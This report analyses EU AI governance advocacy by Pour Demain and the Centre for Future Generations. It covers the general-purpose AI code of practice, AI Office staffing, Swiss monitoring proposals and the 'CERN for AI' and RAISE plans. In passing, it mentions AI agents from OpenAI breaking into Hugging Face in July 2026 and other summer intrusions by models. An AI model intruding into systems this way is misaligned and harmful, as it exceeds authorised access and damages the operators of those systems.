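Farrell and Emborg also explain what a company gains by signing. The Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and must give more detail. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some widely used models are still in their transition period in late 2026.

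The introduction is mostly reliable, but it has at least one apparent error. Its list of 25 signatories leaves out Google, which did sign. The omission is probably accidental, because the introduction lists only Meta and Chinese companies as notable absences.

#### Why a small group explains the law

Pour Demain has not said why it does this, but there are several likely reasons. It wants strong implementation of the code, and companies are more likely to follow a voluntary document they understand. Campaigners and journalists also need to know what a company has promised before they can complain that it broke the promise. Answering common questions on one page also takes less time than answering them one at a time.

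Farrell gives his Pour Demain email address for further questions, so a company lawyer or official who is stuck on a detail may contact the group.

People who explain a law also have some influence over how others read it. Farrell and Emborg mostly describe the rules neutrally, but they warn companies that the alternative to signing may be "more burdensome and time-consuming". They also report that academics, civil society groups and independent experts involved in the drafting have called for almost three times as many staff in two units of the AI Office, so their summary of the law includes an argument for enforcing it properly. Both statements are fair, but readers should know that the site's owner and both authors' employers campaign on AI safety.

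### What the thanks from the European Policy Centre show

Torchio and Goodger thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for "valuable contributions" to their September 2025 brief on the code. The same two organisations were behind the introduction, so the experts, whom the brief does not name, may well have been Farrell and Emborg. The acknowledgement shows that researchers at an established Brussels think tank considered Pour Demain worth consulting, but not what its experts said or whether Torchio and Goodger agreed.

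The two publications contradict each other on whether the code protects whistleblowers. Farrell and Emborg write that it requires companies to do so, while Torchio and Goodger write that the chairs removed this protection. Both may be partly right if the chairs dropped a separate commitment but kept weaker wording in the rules on company governance, where Farrell and Emborg mention the protection.

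They also differ on when the AI Office sees a company's safety report on a new model. Farrell and Emborg say it sees the report before release. Torchio and Goodger say in one place that companies need only provide documents after release, and in another that they must share the full report at the time of release. The timing matters because an official who gets the report on release day cannot prevent harm that starts that day.

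Given these differences, Pour Demain's experts probably did not shape the brief closely, so it would be a mistake to credit the group with the brief's recommendations. These include sharing interim reports before release and extending the copyright rules beyond data that companies collect by crawling the web.

### At least 160 staff by 2030

Pour Demain's most specific known proposal is that the AI Office should have at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Christoph (2026) reports this recommendation in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, along with the group's finding that the Office's projected staff and budget were inadequate for enforcement. Christoph does not explain how the group arrived at 160, and Pour Demain's own report is harder to find than this summary.

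The case for more staff is strong. The AI Office has "sole authority" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). No national regulator can step in, whereas in data protection law a complaint that one national regulator neglects can sometimes move forward elsewhere. The Office's staff have to read technical documents from some of the world's richest companies, test models (if necessary with access to source code) and negotiate over safety measures. Christoph adds that the Digital Omnibus gave the Office more systems to supervise.

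Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. According to Soares's breakdown, the AI safety team and the regulation and compliance team, which do most of the work on general-purpose models, together have 72 people, less than half of what Pour Demain recommended. They would have 110 if the Commission got all the extra posts it has asked for and put them all into these teams. The comparison is rough because Pour Demain may also have counted supervisors in other units.

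A sceptic could answer that 160 officials is a lot for so few companies. Farrell and Emborg put the number of providers with models above the systemic-risk threshold at 11 in August 2025, which would mean about 15 officials per provider. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel and on outside evaluators. In August 2026, the European Commission announced that the Office had appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

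This objection is weaker than it looks, because the transparency and copyright duties apply to many more companies than the 11 and the number of models above the threshold is growing. Panel members are also independent experts, not full-time supervisors, and Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models as even smaller than the Office's own team. But without Pour Demain's calculation, it is hard to know whether the right number is 160 or, say, 120.

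Many others wanted a larger Office, including Interface and the chairs of the code. Torchio and Goodger cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 250 employees, as a model. Pour Demain added a number and a deadline, so readers can check whether the Commission has done enough. Because all of them wanted a larger Office, the Commission's request for more posts is weak evidence for the influence of any one group.

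### The list of risks and the use of fines

Pour Demain's other demands come from joint letters, so they are equally those of its co-signatories. The chairs abolished the lower tier of risks that the signatories of the April 2025 letter had objected to, but the signatories gained less from this than it might seem.

Torchio and Goodger explain that companies now have to analyse whether such risks, including child sexual abuse material and harm to mental health, are systemic in scope. Each company makes the first assessment itself, so if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, it is up to the AI Office to notice and object. The appendix on risks mentions fundamental rights, but Torchio and Goodger still want it to name discrimination.

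The EU dealt more firmly with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images through the Omnibus ban, which does not depend on a company's own assessment. There is no sign that the letter about the code influenced this ban.

In a job advertisement for 2026, Pour Demain claims that its work "contributed to substantial inputs" to the code's development. The claim is consistent with the record, but it concerns what Pour Demain sent to the chairs, not what they accepted.

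The signatories of the November 2026 letter on enforcement wanted the Commission to use powers it has had since August, rather than make new rules. The dispute is about how soon it should use those powers. Christoph explains that before the Commission orders changes to a model, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action. The Commission might therefore fix a problem without imposing a fine.

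Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act within months of the law applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. By that standard, requests for information three months into enforcement of the AI rules are not unusually slow. The letter's signatories could fairly reply that the models involved in the summer's intrusions pose more urgent dangers than a platform's advertising records.

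### Burden and vagueness

techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that some critics argued the code went beyond the AI Act and could stifle innovation. The objection also applies to the position of Pour Demain, which wants the code strongly implemented. A direct reply from the group is hard to find. The closest is in the introduction, where Farrell and Emborg stress that the safety chapter concerns only 5 to 15 companies worldwide. This is a good answer for a start-up that fears the safety rules. It does not help a medium-sized model maker with the paperwork on transparency and copyright, although the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties.

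Lawyers had the opposite complaint. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out that the chairs removed detail from the rules on how companies should assess systemic risk and relied more on general principles, which left "a lack of clarity". The clearest case is the duty to look for risks that nobody has listed, because a company cannot easily know when it has looked hard enough.

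The critics have a point, but a closed list would have drawbacks too. It would give companies certainty but miss any danger not foreseen when it was written, and those dangers matter most to people who worry about advanced AI. Industry also objected to detailed rules while the chairs were drafting, so some vagueness was needed to keep the rules flexible. That vagueness gives the AI Office more work, because its staff have to decide case by case whether a company's methods are good enough, which is probably the best argument for Pour Demain's staffing proposal.

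### Swiss proposals on AI

Pour Demain's early work was about helping the Swiss government find out how people were using AI. In the summer of 2022 it ran a workshop with the Franxini Project, an initiative of the science think tank Reatch, for members of the National Council (the lower house of parliament), civil servants, researchers and businesses. Reatch and Pour Demain's *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, the white paper that followed, proposed two pilot projects:

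- The first would look at one use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as image recognition in hospitals. The Federal Office of Public Health or the cantons' health directors could commission it, and a university could survey hospitals and search publications and patents to find out how common the technology was.
- The second would work out which other areas most needed monitoring, from self-driving cars to weapons, and by what methods.

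Reatch and Pour Demain said Switzerland could borrow a definition of AI from the OECD or the EU, in response to the complaint that nobody agreed on one. They also answered the question of why the government should monitor AI and not all technologies, arguing that specialists would do better work and that other monitoring could continue alongside it. They thought existing law was enough for pilots, though broader monitoring might need new legislation.

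Pour Demain first assured Swiss companies that monitors would study only products already on sale and would get no more access than an ordinary customer. The EU code, which it now wants enforced, goes much further, since evaluators may need to see a model's internal computations, though the two schemes have different purposes.

Members of the National Council had already submitted the first motions on monitoring in the first half of 2022. David Marti and Luca Schaufelberger, whom Weblaw credits with the paper, also made the case for it in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that November. It is unclear whether the government ever ran either pilot.

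For its 2023 study *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, Pour Demain interviewed experts from 38 Swiss organisations about AI in energy and health, according to a summary of the study. The experts expected rapid adoption and benefits such as a more reliable power grid. They were unsure who would be liable for automated decisions, and they lacked test schemes and certificates for AI like those their industries use for other technologies. In July 2024 Marti wrote an article for a Swiss law journal on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that the Swiss government later chose to adopt.

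### Why a Swiss group works on EU law

In the job advertisement, Pour Demain says it works on EU rules because European policy decisions have global implications. Others have made a more concrete case from the Swiss side. Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, told Swissinfo that Swiss companies operating in the EU market will have to comply with the AI Act anyway, and recommended that Switzerland align its own law closely with it. Ibrahim notes in *EU backslides on AI rules* that Swiss digital policy often follows Brussels.

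Another reason applies to general-purpose models. A Swiss hospital that builds on an American model has little power over its maker, and the Swiss government has little more. The Commission can fine the maker or take the model off the EU market, which is very large. If the maker improves the model to satisfy the AI Office, Swiss users will probably get the improved version too.

Pour Demain is at a political disadvantage because Swiss voters elect no members of the European Parliament and their government has no seat in the Council. A Brussels office and the label "European think tank" only partly make up for this. The summit that Switzerland expects to host in 2027 would briefly reverse the situation. Pour Demain wants to use it to make the country "a valuable player in global AI governance", and a Swiss group has better access for that purpose than most of its allies in Brussels.

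## CFG's plans for a European AI research institution

Pour Demain's strategy depends on the EU's power to fine foreign model makers or keep them out of its market. CFG doubted this power would be enough. Its main AI proposal was a "CERN for AI", a large public laboratory where Europe would build advanced AI itself.

CFG published the proposal in two parts. In September 2024, when the group was still called ICFG, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues made the case for the laboratory and estimated its cost. *Building CERN for AI* followed in January 2025 and set out the design. A team of five wrote it after five months of research.

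### Why an institution and not a rule

European law binds a company only if it does business in Europe. A developer that finds the rules too costly can stay out of the European market, and criminals can still use its model to attack European targets. Juijn and colleagues noted that Apple and Meta were already withholding AI products from the EU in 2024. They saw this as a reason not to rely on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of global companies to follow EU rules everywhere because they want to sell in Europe.

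CFG also thought lawmaking was too slow. By its count, work on the AI Act began in 2020 and some duties for high-risk systems would not apply until 2027. The Digital Omnibus has since lengthened that delay. But CFG chose the slowest part of the Act as its example, and the duties that matter most for its argument, those on general-purpose models, began to apply a year after the Act entered into force.

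CFG's scientific argument is stronger. Nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe, and a law cannot require companies to use a method that does not exist. Juijn and colleagues argued that companies copy one another's approaches and avoid research that is likely to fail. A public laboratory could fund several neglected approaches at once, such as building models whose limits researchers can prove mathematically.

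The point about foreign developers is weaker, because a European laboratory would not stop a foreign model from doing harm in Europe either. OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 if Europe had had such a laboratory. At most, the laboratory could have given Europe better defences and more say in international negotiations, both of which CFG hoped for. CFG wanted the laboratory to complement the law, not replace it.

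### Purpose and research

CFG proposed that the laboratory should "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up applications that benefit society. It chose general-purpose AI because such models increasingly match or beat specialised ones, although it left room for specialised systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting the shapes of proteins. The research would fall into four areas:

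- **Foundational:** studying how models work internally, for example, or designing models that reason more reliably.
- **Scaling:** using the resulting methods to train large models, or building large datasets, such as anonymised health records from across the EU.
- **Applied:** tools for cybersecurity, laboratory robots, or software to manage a power grid that runs entirely on renewable energy.
- **Hardware:** chips that use less energy, or that contain tamper-resistant features for checking how people use them.

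CFG wanted at least a quarter of the laboratory's spending on staff and computing to go to foundational research, because it feared that managers would otherwise drift towards quick results. It thought the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only about a tenth of its programmes reached their goals.

### Members and legal form

The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. CFG wanted the last three because they have strong AI researchers and could contribute money. Switzerland would have gained a vote in a major European AI project.

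Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive research. Partial members would take part only in less sensitive work. An existing member would sponsor each new applicant, and the other members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare the legal forms of six existing bodies, including the original CERN, the European Research Council and the Belgian chip research centre Imec. The Good Lobby recommended a Joint Undertaking, a partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, sell products, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU.

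A Joint Undertaking can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the one that runs Europe's public supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. A treaty organisation like the original CERN usually takes years to set up, so the "CERN for AI" would have had a different legal form.

The Joint Undertaking model allows flexible hiring but does not guarantee it. The EU's auditors found that EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, had recruited only 36 staff by the end of 2023. CFG blamed unclear responsibilities and hiring restrictions that EuroHPC had imposed on itself, and wanted the new laboratory's founding rules to avoid both.

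National politicians would sit on the laboratory's board, because CFG thought governments would try to influence it anyway and should do so openly. Two panels of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on training and releasing larger models. Companies could advise but not vote.

The board would set strategy and leave the choice of programmes to the management, since governments might otherwise favour their own industries. This division would be hard to maintain. Juijn and colleagues had themselves complained that political compromises scattered earlier EU spending on AI across many countries, and governments that paid billions for a laboratory would also be tempted to favour their own industries.

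### Management on the ARPA model

CFG borrowed its management model from ARPA, the American defence research agency now known as DARPA. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had recommended this model in his September 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. An ARPA-type agency hires a few programme directors, gives each an ambitious problem and a fixed period of five to seven years, and lets them choose whom to fund.

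Under CFG's plan, a researcher who wanted to design a model that provably stays within certain limits would apply to become a programme director. She would spend three months working out her strategy, budget, measures of success and checkpoints, then defend them before the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. If they approved, she could pay teams at universities and companies in several countries with little further paperwork. At the end, the laboratory would normally publish the results or license them to companies.

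A programme that uses AI to find security flaws in software would run differently, because attackers could use the same results. CFG wanted a permanent team inside the laboratory to do such work. It based this part on "focused research organisations", which hire a full-time team to solve one problem. It also wanted "systems engineers", technically trained staff who would look for links between programmes and for practical uses of their results. DARPA spent 7 to 9% of its research budget on such people in 2017.

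The combination is sensible, since it would let many countries take part without giving all of them access to dangerous research. But there was little evidence that Europeans can copy ARPA. CFG admitted in its blueprint that it was too early to judge the results of ARIA, the British agency that later funded CFG's climate project, or of its German counterpart, SPRIN-D.

### Security and access to models

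Juijn and colleagues use security levels from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that rates the protection of AI models from 1 to 5. Most of the laboratory's research would have level 1 or 2, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. Sensitive work would have level 3 or 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the world's best-equipped hackers.

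Level 5 is meant to withstand those hackers when the target is one of their top priorities. CFG proposed adding it later, as the research became more valuable. But foreign intelligence services might make the laboratory a priority as soon as it had a leading model, and better security takes time to build.

CFG also planned three ways of releasing models, depending on how dangerous they were:

| Risk | Who could use the model |
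|---|---|
| Low | Anyone, because the laboratory would publish it |
| Too high for publication | Approved companies, which would pay for a copy and build services on it |
| Extreme | Customers could send requests, but the laboratory would keep the model on its own computers |

The laboratory would follow a written safety framework of the kind the code of practice, then in draft, would require. A separate governance plan would state in advance which new checks would apply if the laboratory's models reached certain abilities, so that governments did not have to invent them in a crisis. CFG also wanted a unit to collect reports of AI-related threats and pass them to national authorities. The unit would be independent of regulators so that companies could report problems without fear of punishment.

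### What €30–35 billion would buy

CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. The detailed estimate in the 2024 report comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Two mark-ups on the chip price, 28% and 15% |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts of computing equipment at €14 million per megawatt |
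| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other running costs | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

Over three-quarters of the money would therefore go on data centres. These would occupy at most five sites, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data very quickly. The staff would work in a separate research centre, in a city that could attract them.

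Two of the figures do not match CFG's stated assumptions, which give about €5.6 billion for the connections and €0.9 billion for energy. The errors cancel out, so the total is right, but it depends heavily on the price of one company's chips.

CFG wanted the laboratory to have enough computing power to compete with the leading companies by 2026. It would have been very large by European standards. The EU's AI Factories programme, which adds AI computing to public supercomputers, could buy only about 5,000 superchips of the type CFG wanted for any one site. But the laboratory would have been smaller than its main rivals. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, more than twice what CFG wanted to spend in three years.

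The yearly cost of about €10.5 billion is roughly three-quarters of the average annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Juijn and colleagues conceded that moving so much money within the EU budget was unrealistic. They suggested that the member states borrow jointly, as they did during the pandemic, or that the EU, national governments and companies share the funding.

By January 2025 CFG preferred the combination, with extra income from licences and renting out spare computing power. It did not say how much each contributor should pay, which would probably have been the hardest question in any negotiation. The budget also covers only three years. CFG noted that AI chips last about four years, so the laboratory would soon need another large sum to replace them.

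### Objections and CFG's replies

The most obvious objection is the price. Calls for even larger programmes had already drawn criticism. When CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, and the robotics association euRobotics requested €100 billion of public money, Naudé attacked the request in *Why an artificial intelligence moonshot for Europe is a bad idea* as a lifeline for a mediocre industry.

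CFG replied that a large investment is the cautious choice. It expected a few models to win most of the market, so a cheap laboratory with an inferior model would earn almost nothing. A chart in the 2024 report shows returns rising steeply with investment, but its numbers are only illustrative, so it is not evidence for the argument. CFG added that if the project failed, Europe could rent the chips to companies and universities. Rent would recover part of the money, though less each year as the chips aged, and none of the €4.5 billion for staff.

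In January 2025, CFG cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that newcomers with modest resources could catch up. Later that year, its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* in science stressed that DeepSeek had still needed billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure. Both claims can be true, but together they leave it unclear how much money a newcomer needs to catch up.

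Other critics could object that Europe already has public computing centres and research networks. In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) suggested trying out a "CERN for AI" at the existing AI Factories, which would cost far less. CFG answered that the Factories were too small and scattered to produce a leading model, and had no research strategy of their own. That answer is convincing if the aim is to match the leading American models, but much of the foundational research on CFG's list would need less computing power, and the existing centres could host some of it.

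People worried about AI safety have a different complaint. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, names CFG among the supporters of the idea. According to the post, one version of the institution would improve safety by pausing development and merging all the companies' efforts, but governments are unlikely to agree to it. The politically realistic version is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the others, which would probably do little for safety.

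CFG replied that the laboratory would explore safer kinds of AI, protect its dangerous results, and set a standard that others would feel pressure to match, rather than copy the American companies. But in its blueprint, CFG also wanted the laboratory to be capable of one day advancing the abilities of the world's most advanced systems. Only the quarter of the budget for foundational research had a guaranteed link to trustworthiness. The LessWrong objection is therefore serious. A well-run European laboratory might make AI safer, but it would also add a competitor to what Juijn and colleagues themselves described as a race that leads companies to cut corners.

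Some people doubt that governments should develop commercial technology at all. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, CFG accepted that companies are better at quickly making models that customers want. It saw the government's role as paying for risky early research, and pointed out that Apple built the smartphone on publicly funded inventions such as GPS and the internet. This argument cites famous successes but omits the many public technology projects that failed.

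### From von der Leyen's call to RAISE

The idea predates CFG's reports. Science Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a "CERN for AI" for academic researchers in spring 2024, with facilities spread across Europe. In July the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, published *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A data scientist at the think tank later commented on drafts of both CFG reports.

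Ursula von der Leyen adopted the idea on 18 July 2024, in the programme for her second term as Commission president. She promised a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". Two months later, the Commission's new members had the job of fulfilling this promise, according to Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. Draghi's report that September also proposed an AI incubator modelled on CERN, as Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, noted.

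At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, as part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. A business initiative pledged €150 billion of this, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?*. Hogan (2025) reported in *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* that commentators likened the gigafactories to a "CERN for AI", but that some experts doubted they would be enough.

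The Commission returned to the research side in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. When the Commission asked for evidence on its plans for AI in science, CFG submitted a shorter version of its blueprint, adapted to RAISE. CFG again proposed a central team of researchers and a network of ARPA-style programmes. It wanted RAISE to be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, so that RAISE could pay competitive salaries.

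This time CFG suggested that RAISE become the main user of the gigafactory capacity that the EU's share of the funding would pay for, instead of asking for new data centres. This answered much of the objection about cost, because governments were going to pay for the computers anyway.

The Commission presented its strategy on AI in science that October. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen described it as a step towards a "CERN for AI". CFG was disappointed. Max Reddel wrote in its paper *The RAISE trilemma* that the strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". He thought Europe should choose between giving academics access to computers, setting up an ARPA-style agency, and building an advanced laboratory with its own staff.

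CFG's submission had combined the last two. That might have worked with €30 billion, but it is much less plausible on RAISE's budget. Reddel's criticism was therefore fair about the money, although CFG had encouraged the Commission to pursue several aims at once.

The Commission launched the RAISE pilot on 3 November 2025 and described it as a "virtual institute" in the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). It differs from CFG's plans in almost every respect:

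| | CFG's blueprint | CFG's submission on RAISE | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, and applications | The same, with more emphasis on science | Using AI to make scientific discoveries |
| Location | A research centre, a few large data centres and partners across Europe | A research centre and partners across Europe | A network without a single physical centre |
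| Computing power | Its own data centres | The public share of the gigafactories | €600 million of access to gigafactories |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | No figure | €107 million |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | Independent body, perhaps a Joint Undertaking | Pilot within Horizon Europe |

*EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* (CADE) describes the network and its €107 million budget. *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) lists the gigafactory access and another €75 million for training researchers. The gigafactory money is almost six times the pilot's budget, so it must come from a separate one. Even if all three sums are separate, they total about 2.5% of CFG's estimate.

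*The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science Business, makes a similar complaint to CFG's: Europe needs a real research centre on the CERN model, and the Commission's initiatives fall far short of one. The Commission could answer that a pilot is a test and that it can expand RAISE later.

### CFG's claim of influence

The Centre for Future Generations claims in its annual report for 2025 that the January blueprint "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". On the same page, it says it wrote and published the blueprint after von der Leyen mentioned the idea in 2024.

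CFG's first report came out almost seven weeks after von der Leyen's call. CFG's press release, *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path* (2024), is dated 4 September 2024, and SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* gives the same publication date. CFG may have started work before July, but the report could have prompted the promise only if officials saw a draft, and CFG does not claim that they did.

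The idea was therefore already near the top of the agenda when CFG first wrote about it at length. The blueprint could still have helped keep it there, particularly since von der Leyen was by then talking mainly about data centres. It was unusually detailed and received press attention, including a full article in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* in February 2025. The team also had contacts in Parliament. Bálint Pataki had been an assistant to Eva Maydell, an MEP who commented on a draft.

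CFG does not appear to have strongly influenced RAISE. The pilot lacks two of CFG's unusual proposals, the central team and the independent legal form. The closest match is access to gigafactories, which CFG had suggested in its submission. But the Commission had included both RAISE and the gigafactories in the same action plan, so officials could easily have connected them without CFG's help. The record suggests that CFG gave substance to an existing promise, then failed to persuade the Commission to carry it out on the scale CFG wanted.

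### Scenarios for the future of AI

In June 2025 CFG published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, five interactive scenarios of how AI could change society. It later used its small ACX grant to bring them to officials. Each scenario is a consistent story about what might happen, not a prediction, and officials can test a plan against several of them. For instance, the "CERN for AI" would be a poor investment if AI progress stopped soon after the laboratory bought its chips, but an urgent one if a few foreign companies pulled far ahead.

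CFG followed the scenarios with work on the geopolitics of AGI, examining how advanced AI could change Europe's strategic position and what choices European governments have. This led CFG to return to its argument that Europe should help build the technology.

CFG says that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report "referenced" some of its thinking about AI's effect on jobs, but it gives no page number or quotation. Such a reference would not mean that the Commission had adopted the five scenarios or agreed with CFG about the pace of AI.

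### The Enforcement Tracker

CFG's main work on existing rules is the Enforcement Tracker, which it kept after Arq was created. CFG says the tracker shows "where the rules bite and where gaps remain" in the AI Act and the EU's older digital laws.

CFG's tracker had little to record about general-purpose models in 2025, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for them. The older laws are more informative for now. For example, authorities have enforced the data protection rules since 2018, long enough for CFG to see how often investigations lead to fines and how many years they take. The AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic are the tracker's first important cases under the rules for general-purpose models.
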